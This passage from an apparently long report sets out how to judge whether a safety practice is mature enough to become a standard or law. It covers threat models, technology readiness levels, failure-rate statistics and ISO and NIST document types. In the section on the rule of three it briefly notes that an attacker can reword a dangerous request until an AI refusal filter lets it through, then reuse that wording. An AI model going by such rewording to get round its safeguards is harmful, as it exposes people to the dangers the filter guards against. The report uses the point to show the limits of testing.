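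Eleven years of survival is weak evidence that a scheme will last much longer. Suppose a scheme has the same chance of breaking in each year it survives. If its median life were two and a half years, it would have only about a 5% chance of lasting eleven, so surviving that long is fairly good evidence against such a short median life. But a scheme with a median life of eleven years would survive that long half the time, and would then have an even chance of breaking in the next eleven. Survival is even weaker evidence in a competition with many entrants, because a few weak schemes will probably get through several rounds by luck.

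An assessor learns less from counting years than from recording how many independent teams attacked the practice, what access and rewards they had, and whether they published their failed attacks. Partial successes also matter because they can show which assumption might fail, as the two earlier attacks on SIDH did without breaking SIKE. A practice's age is not evidence of maturity if nobody has seriously attacked it, as was the case with password expiry before 2010.

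### Drafting time and the life of an assumption

Rules take time to write, and the threat model ages meanwhile. If assumptions have a median life of *m* years, the share of threat models that still hold after *t* years is:

0.5^(t/m)

In an invented example, threat models have a median life of two years and a standard takes three years to draft. About 35% of the threat models still hold when the standard comes out (0.5 to the power of 1.5). If the committee first reviews the standard five years later, eight years after drafting began, about 6% still hold (0.5 to the power of 4).

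A threat model can have a median life of two years even if none of its assumptions is fragile. If a practice depends on five independent assumptions, each with a median life of ten years, the whole set has a median life of two years. For a threat model to have an 80% chance of lasting eight years, its median life would have to be about 25 years.

The formula assumes that failure is equally likely every year and that the committee never updates its draft. Real committees revise drafts in response to new information, and they can plan for foreseeable changes such as faster computers. A failed assumption may also weaken a practice without making it useless. The percentages are therefore useful only for comparing the two speeds, and the two-year median is not an estimate for any real field.

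Real drafting times are of the same order. The National Bureau of Standards circulated a draft of its password standard in 1980 and held a workshop, where participants found its five proposed security levels unworkable. It published a revised version for comment in July 1981 and the final standard in May 1985, which took effect in June 1986 and remained in place until its withdrawal in February 2005. NIST released the first public draft of its current login rules, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2022), on 16 December 2022 and the final text in July 2025, just over two and a half years later. If threat models have a median life of two years, about 41% would survive the drafting of the login rules, and about 12% would survive the six years from the first draft of the password standard to its effective date. Both periods leave out any work before the first draft.

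### Rules that leave the defence open

Security standards often succeed even though attackers keep changing, which seems to be a reason not to require a stable threat model. Many last because they set a goal or a process and let each organisation choose its defence. Such rules depend on fewer assumptions, so fewer things can make them obsolete.

Several of the current login rules allow for changing threats. Organisations must reject passwords on a list of common or stolen ones, and they can update that list at any time. They should increase the computation each guess requires as computers get faster. They should also record which method they used to scramble each password, so that they can move to a new one. When there is evidence that a password has been compromised, they must have it changed, whatever technique the thief used. In 2017 NIST also reserved the right to change the status of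 codes sent over the telephone network as threats evolved.

A rule can appear to leave the choice of defence open and still prescribe one. The 1985 standard said it specified only "what criteria shall be met" and left the means to each agency. But one of those criteria was the one-year limit on password lifetime, which is itself a means of keeping thieves out. The 2004 guideline came closer to setting a goal, because it capped an attacker's chance of guessing a password and let designers balance password length against lockouts. But its measure of password strength assumed an attacker who knew only the username and guessed through the login page, so it did not cover an attacker who already had the previous password.

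However, open rules are harder to enforce. An inspector can check a one-year limit in a minute, but judging whether a company has responded sensibly to new attacks takes expertise, and a process that nobody tests can become a formality, as the steamboat inspections of 1838 did. The objection is a good reason to codify goals and processes earlier than particular defences, but the assessor still has to list the assumptions behind the goal.

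### Judging the threat model

The verdict applies to a particular wording of the rule, because "change the password every year" and "change it after a compromise" depend on different assumptions.

- **Met:** the assumptions are in writing, and somebody has checked those that are open to checking. If the practice faces opponents, independent teams have attacked it in earnest and published what they found. The essential assumptions are likely to last until the first review, or the rule names a body that can change the defence quickly when one fails. The boiler pressure test meets this measure because steam does not adapt.
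- **Partly met:** the essential assumptions hold today and have survived real attacks, but one of them could fail before the first review and the rule has no quick way to respond. SIKE was in this position in early July 2022. A committee can codify the goal in such a case and keep the method replaceable.
- **Not met:** nobody has listed the assumptions, or an essential one is false, unchecked although a check is possible, or likely to fail before the rule takes effect. The password rule of 1985 falls here, since nobody had compared old passwords with new ones.

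## Testing readiness and operating record

A threat model can be correct even if the equipment that relies on it has never left the laboratory. An assessor therefore also has to ask how realistic the trials of a practice have been and how much experience they supply. A practice can do well on one question and poorly on the other. For example, a rocket part that has flown once has faced the most realistic conditions possible, but a single flight is very weak evidence of how often the part fails.

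### NASA's nine levels

Engineers usually grade realism on a scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs). According to NASA, its researcher Stan Sadin devised the first, seven-level version in 1974, and the agency adopted nine levels in the 1990s. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* gives each level a definition and an exit criterion, which is usually a document such as a test report.

A growing crack in a boiler gives off faint bursts of sound. Suppose an alarm shuts down the burner when it detects them.

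| TRL | What the level requires | What the makers of the crack alarm have done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Published a paper showing that growing cracks in steel emit sound |
| 2 | A concept or application | Described how an alarm could use the sound, without testing the idea |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Picked up the sound of a crack in a steel bar |
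| 4 | Components validated in a laboratory | Connected a sensor, an amplifier and software on a bench and detected cracks with them |
| 5 | Components validated in a relevant environment | Detected a crack in a hot, pressurised test vessel while playing recorded burner noise |
| 6 | A prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment | Run a prototype on a full-sized test boiler |
| 7 | A prototype demonstrated in the operational environment | Run the prototype on a working boiler in a factory |
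| 8 | The final system completed and qualified by tests | Passed every test with the finished product, including its manuals and training |
| 9 | The final system proven in successful operation | Sold it to factories, where it does its job in normal service |

Safety equipment has a particular difficulty at level 7. The makers can run the alarm in a factory, but no factory owner will let a dangerous crack grow in a working boiler to see whether the alarm notices. They may have to play it a recorded crack instead, so the surroundings are real and the danger is not. An assessor should record the realism of each separately. (On the strict German reading of the state of the art, only level 9 would count as proof in practice.)

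### Programmes that started too early

The best evidence that technology readiness levels (TRLs) predict programme outcomes comes from weapons development. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, studied 23 technologies from six companies and five military programmes. It asked managers to rate how mature each technology was when it was included in a product's design. According to GAO's *Best Practices* (1999), programmes whose key technologies started at TRL 6 to 8 had met their cost, schedule and performance targets or were on course to do so. Military programmes that accepted technologies at TRL 5 or below had large overruns.

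For example, Ford spent ten years bringing voice controls to level 8 before putting them in a Jaguar, and the car had no cost growth or delay. The Army's "brilliant anti-armor submunition" began with technologies at levels 2 and 3, and its cost grew by 88% and its schedule by 62%. The Comanche helicopter, with technologies at levels 3 to 5, grew by 101% in cost and 120% in schedule, though GAO cautions that changes in the programme's scope, funding and pace also contributed.

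Larger samples showed a similar pattern. In a 2006 GAO review of 52 programmes, development costs had grown by an average of 34.9% where the technology was immature at the start and 4.8% where it was mature. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), which covers 62 weapon systems, gives figures of 32.3% and 2.6%. The two reviews probably share many programmes, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

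The Pentagon has continued to start programmes before their technology is mature. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examines a fast acquisition route meant to deliver within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with technology at technology readiness level 6 or lower. The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and went into full-rate production within five years.

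GAO's advice on which technology readiness level (TRL) to require has hardly changed since 1999, when it recommended roughly TRL 7 before the Pentagon commits to developing and producing a weapon. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) sets "at least a TRL 6 and preferably a TRL 7" as the point for moving a technology into a product. In 2026 GAO again treated TRL 7 as mature, except for satellites, which need only TRL 6 because testing in space is hard. It also recommended that programmes on the fast route either start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

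These comparisons are not experiments, and programmes that rely on immature technology may be more ambitious in other ways too and might have overrun anyway. The managers in the 1999 study also rated their technologies in retrospect, when many knew how the product had turned out. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) mentions two further studies. One, of 37 weapon systems, found that technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on delays. The other found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and how well a programme performed. If both are right, programmes benefit from mature technology but not from the formal assessment itself.

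GAO also measured cost and delay, and a helicopter can be late without being unsafe. Its findings matter for codification because a rule with a deadline puts companies in the same position as a programme manager who has to accept an unfinished technology. GAO found that these managers had little choice but to hope the technology would mature, under pressures that made this less likely. A regulator who required the crack alarm at level 5 would make every boiler owner pay for its development, with no assurance that it would ever work. Since GAO recommends level 7 just to start developing a product, a rule that obliges other people to buy one should require a higher level.

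### Where the levels mislead

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and identified 15 problems with the technology readiness level scale. The journal version, *Technology readiness levels* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020), reports 19 interviews. Three of the problems matter most in deciding whether to codify a practice.

Assigning a level involves what NASA calls "judgment calls", such as whether equipment is close enough to the final design to count as a prototype. An engineering manager at John Deere said that people who favour a technology will inevitably rate it higher than others do. Reviewers at Bombardier read the same definition but disagreed about whether it required a physical test or only a simulation. NASA's table is also inconsistent, with "operational environment" in the heading for level 6 and "relevant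 environment" in the description below it. GAO adds that contractors may be too optimistic about maturity, especially before they have won the contract. An assessor should therefore ask for the test report and treat the level as shorthand for its results.

Integration is a weak point because engineers usually rate each component separately. A technology manager at BP with 18 years in the industry traced many of the big mistakes he had seen to the interfaces between parts. Under NASA's rule, a system is only as mature as its least mature element, and if nobody has ever run the parts together, the system gets a lower level than any of them. But this rule can exaggerate a small problem. In BP's example, one new type of outlet valve at level 3 pulled an entire blowout preventer, the large valve assembly that seals an oil well, down to level 3, although a quick test in a pressure chamber would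 have brought the valve up to 5.

The third complaint is that levels do not fall when the setting changes, even though they should under NASA's rules. A proven system put into a different design and a different environment drops to level 5, at least at first, and may return to 6 or 7 if analysis shows that the differences are small. A crack alarm with years of service in textile mills would be at level 5 on a ship, where the engines make different noises. But a NASA interviewee said the agency was still considering whether replacing one part of a level 9 vehicle lowers the level of the whole vehicle. Old ratings also don't expire automatically, though experts told GAO that a rating stays good for only one to six months.

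The scale also doesn't account for attackers. In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested the encryption method SIKE on real web connections. Under NASA's definitions, that was a demonstration in the operational environment, but it didn't reveal the weakness that let an attack break SIKE three years later.

### Levels for machine learning

Machine-learning systems get much of their behaviour from data, so a change in the data can invalidate earlier test results even if the code stays the same. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) adapts NASA's technology readiness scale to account for this. The adapted scale has ten levels, 0 to 9, with requirements for data and reviewers at the levels leading up to a product.

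At level 0, researchers have an idea and may have no data. At level 1 they run small experiments on sample data, which may be synthetic, and at level 2 they use simulated conditions that closely match the real ones. Level 3 is mostly about improving the code. Real, representative data become essential at level 4, because Lavin and colleagues do not accept synthetic data as sufficient for confidence in a particular use, however carefully checked. Developers also tend to discover at this level how much noisier the real world is than their research data. At level 5 the model becomes part of a larger product, and Lavin and colleagues say many organisations skip this stage by mistake. At level 6, developers bring the code up to the quality that users need and check how the model performs when the data in service differ from the training data. The last three levels cover integration, final testing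 and deployment.

A laboratory head can approve level 0 alone, but engineers join the review at level 3, and by level 5 the working group must be interdisciplinary. A short document called a TRL Card records methods, assumptions and ethical questions at each stage. Lavin and colleagues also expect that a team will sometimes find a problem and return to an earlier level, which they call a "switchback". Monitoring continues after deployment, according to the summary of the scheme in *RAIL* (2026).

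This scale is more useful to a company's own engineers than NASA's because it specifies which data to test on, but it works less well for comparing companies, since each developer chooses its own reviewers. An outsider who hears that a filter for dangerous requests is at level 8 still needs to know which requests the company tested it on.

Some defence researchers want to go further. *RAIL* cites interviews in which defence experts called the ordinary scale ineffective for AI, and case studies in which commercially mature systems at TRL 9 scored as low as 1 on an AI readiness scale. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes adding five criteria for military systems: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. These are sensible things to ask about. But a single grade that combines them would hide which one was missing,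 and nobody has a generally accepted way to measure some of them, alignment above all. An assessor does better to keep the TRL for the realism of the trials and judge the rest separately. (The assurance levels proposed for AI audits grade something else again, namely how much confidence an audit can justify.)

### The rule of three

A product can reach level 9 after one successful mission. To learn how often it fails, somebody has to count.

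Suppose a safety device fails on a share *p* of the occasions when someone needs it, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run would have been unlikely, say less than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

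p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so 300 such trials give a bound of about 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. If one of them fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total, because the 3 becomes 4.7. After a single successful trial, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%, so a product can be "flight proven" while its failure rate is almost completely unknown.

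The bound holds only if the trials resemble the situations in which people will rely on the device, in roughly the right proportions, and somebody notices each failure. Playing the same recorded crack to the alarm 30,000 times mostly shows that it can detect that recording. The rule also fails against an attacker. If an AI system refuses 30,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests, its failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below 1 in 10,000. But an attacker can keep rewording a request until something works and then use that wording every time, so a failure rate measured on random requests doesn't limit how often he succeeds.

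### How far a car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. The paper's example is a hypothetical test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the fleet has to show about deaths | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
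|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first figure again comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million. The other two are much larger because testers must observe enough deaths to estimate a rate. All three use 95% confidence, and the last is also large enough that a car that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing.

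Even the easiest of these tests, 275 million miles without a death, would reject many good cars. A car twice as safe as a human driver would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of none. Testing for more common harms takes much less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches them on that measure. The same fleet could cover that distance in about two months.

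Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that self-driving cars are safe before they go on sale, and that developers and regulators also need other methods. Real fleets have since grown far beyond the 100 cars in their example, and Waymo's driverless taxis passed 100 million miles in July 2025. But the taxis covered most of that distance with the public on board or around them, after regulators had allowed them on the roads. Much of the operating record needed to judge rare harms can only come after the decision it was meant to inform, which is a reason to permit such technologies in stages.

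### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation authorities expect a critical airliner system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that a computer program meets such a target. By the rule of three, showing this through testing with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

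Their argument can also start from what an assessor ought to believe. Suppose he has no idea of the failure rate and gives every value the same weight. After *t* hours without a failure, he should put the chance of another *s* hours without one at

t / (t + s)

A program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 10,000 without failing, and about 1 chance in 100,000 of doing so for a billion. Testing therefore justifies confidence only for a period about as long as the test.

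Littlewood and Strigini also reviewed the kinds of evidence engineers can use alongside testing, and thought none of them could close a gap of that size. Fixing bugs as they appear improves a program, but progress slows because the remaining bugs are the ones that rarely cause failures. Programmers who write separate versions of the same program tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, so the versions do not fail independently. A mathematical proof shows that the program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Good development methods help, but nobody knows by how much.

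Prior evidence can nevertheless add a lot of confidence if it supports the claim that a program has no dangerous faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) developed a way to combine such a claim with test results. If an assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the program is free of such faults, and it then runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is at least 97%, even on the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining 10%. Without that prior confidence, the figure was 50%. The question is then whether the 90% is justified. Proof and inspection might justify it for a short program with a simple job, but it is hard to see what would for a large neural network, whose developers cannot list its possible faults.

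### Proven in use

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdown controls, lets a manufacturer argue from operating experience that a component is "proven in use". The manufacturer must analyse how a specific configuration has performed in service and show that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for the intended job. The component must have a clearly limited function, and its past conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or close enough.

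An annex on software quantifies this. At the highest of the standard's four safety levels, a system that acts only on demand may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. To claim that with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs 30,000 demands without a failure. The lowest level allows at most one failure in 10 demands, so it requires only 30. A system that works continuously needs 300 million hours without a failure for the highest level. The annex also assumes that someone would have detected any failure. Many commercial records do not meet that condition, because customers often restart a device that has stopped working without telling the manufacturer.

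The phrase "specific configuration" means that a changed product restarts the count. The loss of the first Ariane 5 shows why. The rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch on 4 June 1996. Its guidance units used software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed much faster, and a value related to that speed became too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The main unit and its backup both shut down for this reason. The software was unchanged, but none of its flights on Ariane 4 had exposed it to these conditions.

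Not every change requires a complete restart. If the makers of the crack alarm change only the colour of its casing, an engineer can show that the old evidence still applies. This is much harder to show for a new version of the detection software, and harder still for a retrained neural network, because training can alter its response to any input. A company that replaces such a model every three months would need about 330 relevant demands a day, all handled correctly, to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 before the next replacement. A busy online service might have that many, but a safeguard against a rare kind of attack would not, except in deliberate tests.

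### When nothing has gone wrong

A clean safety record may be due to the practice, to something else, or to luck. By June 2015, American airliners had gone more than thirteen years without a successful hijacking or bombing. That month, ABC News reported that undercover government testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners' ability to find such items was therefore probably not the main reason the aircraft had stayed safe.

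*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Some of its software came from an earlier model, the Therac-20, which had no such accidents. The Therac-20 had at least one of the same dangerous faults, but separate protective circuits stopped the beam. The manufacturer left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software, whose good record had depended on the circuits.

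The rule of three helps to judge whether a clean record is due to the practice or to luck. If *E* is the number of accidents expected without the practice, the chance of seeing none even if the practice does nothing is about e⁻ᴱ, which falls to 5% when *E* is 3. A clean record is therefore good evidence that a practice prevents accidents only if at least about three would have been expected without it. In the 1880s, about one boiler in 500 exploded each year. If crack alarms had been fitted to 100 boilers for a year, there would have been an 82% chance of no explosion even if the alarms did nothing. With 1,500 boilers, a year without an explosion would have been good evidence that the alarms worked. Boilers today explode far less often, so a similar trial would need many more of them.

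Near misses make up for some of this because they are more frequent. If the alarm stays silent and an inspector later finds a large crack, the alarm has failed even though nobody was hurt. If it sounds and the inspector finds a crack, it has probably prevented an accident. But near misses only help if people treat them as evidence. The space shuttle flew 24 missions without losing a crew before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the boosters on several of those flights, and managers had taken the safe landings as a sign that the damage was tolerable. By the rule of three, 24 successes are compatible with losing as many as one flight in eight. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, found that some managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost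 2 of its 135 missions.

A count of near misses can also rise because people have started to report them, so an assessor should check how reporting has changed before concluding that the danger has increased.

Comparisons estimate what would have happened without the practice. The best design is to introduce the practice at randomly chosen sites before the others. Where that is impossible, a comparison group of the kind Lane proposes can be used. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles driven by its driverless taxis with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so the comparison provides useful evidence about serious injuries but little about deaths. It is also a company's study of its own product, so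 an outside team should repeat it.

Engineers can plant known faults (fault injection) without waiting for accidents. If they play the alarm recordings of 60 different cracks at unannounced times and it detects every one, the rule of three puts its miss rate at 5% or less for cracks of that kind. Sixty tests are practical where 1,500 boiler-years may not be. But engineers can plant only the faults they have thought of. The recordings come from cracks that somebody noticed, and the cracks that matter most may sound different. Fault injection also tests only whether the practice catches a fault, so the assessor still needs evidence of how often such faults occur and whether catching them prevents the harm.

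### Judging readiness and record

Realism and quantity need separate verdicts. For the realism of the trials:

- **Met:** the practice has worked in its final form in the setting that the rule will cover, or has passed full tests for that setting (TRL 8 or 9), with all its parts running together.
- **Partly met:** a prototype has worked in that setting or in a close imitation of it (TRL 6 or 7). A committee can publish guidance or support pilot projects at this stage, but should not require everyone to buy the equipment.
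- **Not met:** only components or laboratory versions have worked (TRL 5 or lower), or the practice reached its level in a different setting and nobody has tested it again.

For the operating record, the assessor first has to state the highest failure rate that the rule can tolerate:

- **Met:** the current version has had enough independent trials in relevant conditions to show a lower rate, which means at least three divided by the tolerable rate if there were no failures. Somebody was looking for failures, and near misses, a comparison or planted faults show that the practice itself prevents harm.
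- **Partly met:** people use the practice in earnest and record what happens, but the record is too short for the tolerable rate, belongs partly to an earlier version, or consists only of an absence of accidents.
- **Not met:** nobody has used the practice in earnest, nobody has kept count of its failures, or the count shows that it fails more often than the rule can tolerate.

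## From test results to a decision on what to codify

An assessor who applies all five tests to the four parts of a practice will have up to twenty verdicts, and they will usually be mixed. A committee or legislature then has to decide which parts to codify, how binding to make them, and when to review them.

### Grading each part

The assessor can combine the verdicts in five steps:

1. Write out the exact wording of the proposed rule and divide it into terms, process steps, measurement method and pass mark.
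2. Grade each part on every test that applies to it. Some cells stay empty, since a definition has no technology readiness level.
3. Look for failures that rule a part out whatever its other grades.
4. Ask whether a strength elsewhere makes up for each remaining weakness.
5. Choose the most binding document that the grades support, and set a date for grading the part again.

Every grade needs a date and a sentence or two of evidence so that others can check it. For a grade of "not met", the assessor should also record whether the evidence is missing or unfavourable. If nobody has compared results between laboratories, a trial may provide the missing evidence within a year. If realistic trials have shown that dangerous products score well, the committee needs a different method.

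Take the crack alarm again, and suppose that some factories now run it in normal service. A committee is considering a rule with this content. A dangerous crack is one at least 5 millimetres deep. Owners must fit the alarm, test it monthly and shut down the burner when it sounds. Testers must play it recordings of real cracks at unannounced times and count the misses, and it may miss no more than 5%. The (invented) grades are:

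| Part | Agreement | Measures | Threat model | Readiness | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Met | Met | – | – | – |
| Process steps | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Met | Partly met |
| Measurement method | Met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Pass mark | Not met | Not met | Met | – | Not met |

The terms test well because inspectors who examine the same crack agree on whether it is dangerous. Most boiler makers and inspectors support the process steps, but few owners have fitted the alarm, and it has been in service for only two years. Laboratories get similar results with recordings from one kind of steel, and nobody has tried another. Owners want an alarm to pass if it misses up to 10% of cracks, while inspectors want a limit of 2%. Two laboratories can also differ by 4 percentage points on the same alarm, so an alarm that actually misses 3% of cracks could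 easily fail.

### Failures that decide the matter

Turning such grades into points and adding them up can hide a serious failure on one criterion. Suppose "met" is worth two points and "partly met" one. In the early 1970s, an assessor could have given the tunnel test for flammability two points each for agreement, threat model and readiness, one for its record, and none for how well it measured plastic foams. The test would have scored seven out of ten, even though the foams would have engulfed a room in under two minutes.

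Some failures should therefore rule a part out on their own:

- A pass mark needs a valid measurement method. If the method does not meet the measurement test, no number is defensible. If it partly meets the test, the committee can publish a trial figure, but nobody should fail because of it.
- A measurement method needs agreed terms, or testers will count different things.
- Any part that depends on a false assumption about the threat has to go. Regular password changes were in this position once Zhang and colleagues had shown how often the old password led to the new one.
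- A practice that fails more often than the rule can tolerate is unfit to be compulsory, however popular it is.
- Equipment at TRL 5 or lower is not ready for a rule that makes other people buy it.

If a committee has to drop the measurement method, it must also drop the pass mark, but it can usually keep the terms.

### Which strengths can make up for weaknesses

Proof that a practice works can make up for a lack of agreement about it, as it does at the middle German level, the state of the art. This is reasonable when the people who object have not tried the practice or would have to pay for it, but not when they have found a fault in the evidence.

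Agreement among practitioners is a poor substitute for proof that a practice works, since they can share a mistake. Agreement matters more for terms, because the choice between two workable definitions is partly arbitrary and consistent use matters most.

A short operating record is less of a problem if planted faults show that the practice catches what it should. These tests cover only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, so they might raise a grade from "not met" to "partly met" but no further. Good results on the other tests do not make up for a fragile threat model, because a defence that has worked for years can fail when an attacker has a new idea. The committee can accept more fragile assumptions if the rule names a body that can replace the defence within weeks.

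For the crack alarm, the committee should leave out the pass mark but can codify the terms, the process steps and the measurement method, though not all in the same kind of document.

### Choosing the kind of document

International standards bodies publish several kinds of document because their committees often have something useful to say before they can agree on a standard. ISO publishes a technical specification when work is still under technical development or when immediate agreement on an international standard is not possible. A technical report contains only information, such as survey results or an account of current practice, and may not include requirements. A committee can also issue a publicly available specification quickly to meet an urgent market need.

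The grades map onto these documents roughly as follows:

| Document | What it can do | Grades it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Inform, without requirements | Any, if the report states them openly |
| Technical specification | Set requirements on trial | No decisive failure, and at least "partly met" on every test that applies |
| International standard | Set requirements for common and repeated use | "Met" on every test that applies, or a convincing offset |
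| Law that names a goal | Oblige people to reach a result by a method of their choice | A goal whose assumptions hold, and an authority able to judge whether people have reached it |

Technical specifications are useful partly because the ISO and IEC rules have allowed competing ones, provided they do not conflict with an existing international standard. Two groups with different ways of testing crack alarms could each publish a specification, and laboratories could then find out which method works better. With a full standard, the committee would have to choose a method before laboratories had compared them.

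The law in the last row does not continue the rising maturity of the three documents before it, because documents differ in how specific they are as well as in how firmly they bind. A law that names a goal binds very firmly but is hardly specific at all, so it can come before anyone has settled on a method. NIST similarly prefers standards that focus on outcomes because they leave organisations free to choose how to achieve them.

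That freedom leaves the judgment about maturity to whoever applies the law. California's frontier AI law, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how the state implements the law matters for AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. A goal that nobody can measure also leaves enforcement to opinion, as the word "sound" did in the steamboat act of 1838.

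The crack alarm could appear in all four documents. Its terms are ready for a standard. The process steps and the measurement method belong in a technical specification, and a technical report could give the miss rates found so far and show how much they vary between laboratories. A legislature that wants to act at once could require boiler owners to take effective measures to detect dangerous cracks, and accept the alarm as one way of doing so.

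### Expiry dates and short reviews

A committee can publish a document earlier if it can also correct it sooner. ISO has long had its committees review international standards at least every five years and technical specifications every three. It recommends that a technical specification last no more than six years, and a publicly available specification that has not become a standard after six years is a candidate for withdrawal. Slides on the ISO and IEC procedures by Japan's standards bodies, JISC/JSA (2026), also refer to a "stability date". A committee has to decide what to do with a document before that date and should consider, among other things, whether the document is out of date.

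If nobody acts, a rule with a review clause stays in force, while a rule with an expiry clause lapses. The people who want to keep a rule with an expiry clause therefore have to bring the evidence. The US password standard of 1985 remained in place for almost twenty years. If it had been due to expire in 1990, someone would at least have had to ask whether changing passwords worked.

A sound rule with an expiry date can lapse because the legislature is busy, and companies may put off buying equipment if they expect the duty to end. Renewal can also become a formality. A committee can reduce these problems by stating in advance what evidence renewal will require, for instance a comparison of factories with and without the alarm. It should also name events that trigger an earlier review, such as a successful attack or a new kind of product.

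Correcting a mistake takes longer than the review interval. If a committee reviews a rule after three years and needs two more to replace it, a rule that was wrong from the start will stay in force for five years.

### How NIST ranks its topics

The most explicit official attempt to sort AI topics by readiness is the NIST plan of 2024, which the agency reissued in April 2025. NIST used four criteria:

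- Experts and other interested parties have identified a well-defined and widely recognised need for an international standard.
- Involvement from around the world would make the standard faster to produce, better, more relevant or more widely adopted.
- Timely delivery would make the standard much more useful, for example because other standards depend on it.
- The scientific groundwork exists, or researchers can extend it far enough.

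The criteria sorted the topics into three tiers. The top tier, "urgently needed and ready for standardization", has eight topics, including terminology, methods of measurement, risk management, security and incident response. The middle tier covers topics that are needed but require more scientific work or maturity first: data sets for testing, measurements of the resources that AI models consume, and checks on whether organisations conform to standards. The bottom tier, which still needs significant foundational work, includes ways of explaining a model's output and of arranging how people and AI systems work together.

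Only the last of the four criteria is about maturity. The other three concern how much good a standard would do, so a topic can rank higher because people badly need a standard. That suits the plan's purpose, which was to decide where to send experts, but a committee would be wrong to treat the top tier as a list of settled practices. NIST says a topic in that tier needs a strong scientific basis for only one of its sub-topics.

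NIST placed measurement in its top tier, but not every part of it was equally ready to standardise. NIST thought there was a good basis for standards on methods that apply to many kinds of test, such as how to show that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. It wanted further work before standardising some red-teaming protocols, some ways of measuring how well safeguards work, and the choice of tests for safety risks. Risk management was also in the top tier, but NIST listed how organisations should decide how much risk to tolerate as needing more foundational work. In the terms used here, the process steps were closer to being ready to codify than the pass mark was.

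Two of the topics were in the middle tier because other work had to come first. Nobody can check conformity with a practice until a standard defines it, and a shared data set for testing requires prior agreement on what to test. The same dependence between parts makes some failures decisive in the grading scheme.

### Drafting before the committee meets

NIST also tries to shorten the route from research to standard. Standards committees can be slow, and AI standards need a wider range of expertise than they usually attract. In its Zero Drafts project, which went online in March 2025, NIST asks the public which topics to take up, publishes an outline, collects comments, and writes a draft that is as complete as possible. It then submits the draft as a proposal to a standards body, which runs its normal process and will probably change the text. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz calls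 this "pre-standardization", meaning work that prepares for a formal standard without having the force of one.

NIST offered four topics and chose two. It published the first full draft on one, public documentation of models and data sets, in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. The other, on testing and evaluation, was still an outline at the end of July. It is planned as a general framework with clear concepts, in which each organisation sets its own requirements and objectives, and will not focus on specific test methods. NIST is thus proposing to codify terms and process steps but leave measurement methods and pass marks open. The grades for a practice like the crack alarm would support the same approach.

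The project speeds up drafting, but it adds no evidence that a practice works. A committee that receives a polished draft may also find it harder to reject the underlying idea. NIST partly guards against this by limiting the drafts to topics with a "science-backed body of work".

### Best practice first in Britain

The United Kingdom has chosen a similar order with less formality. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, set out its plan on 12 October 2026 in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. AISI explains there that AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. It intends to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and does not seek to impose requirements.

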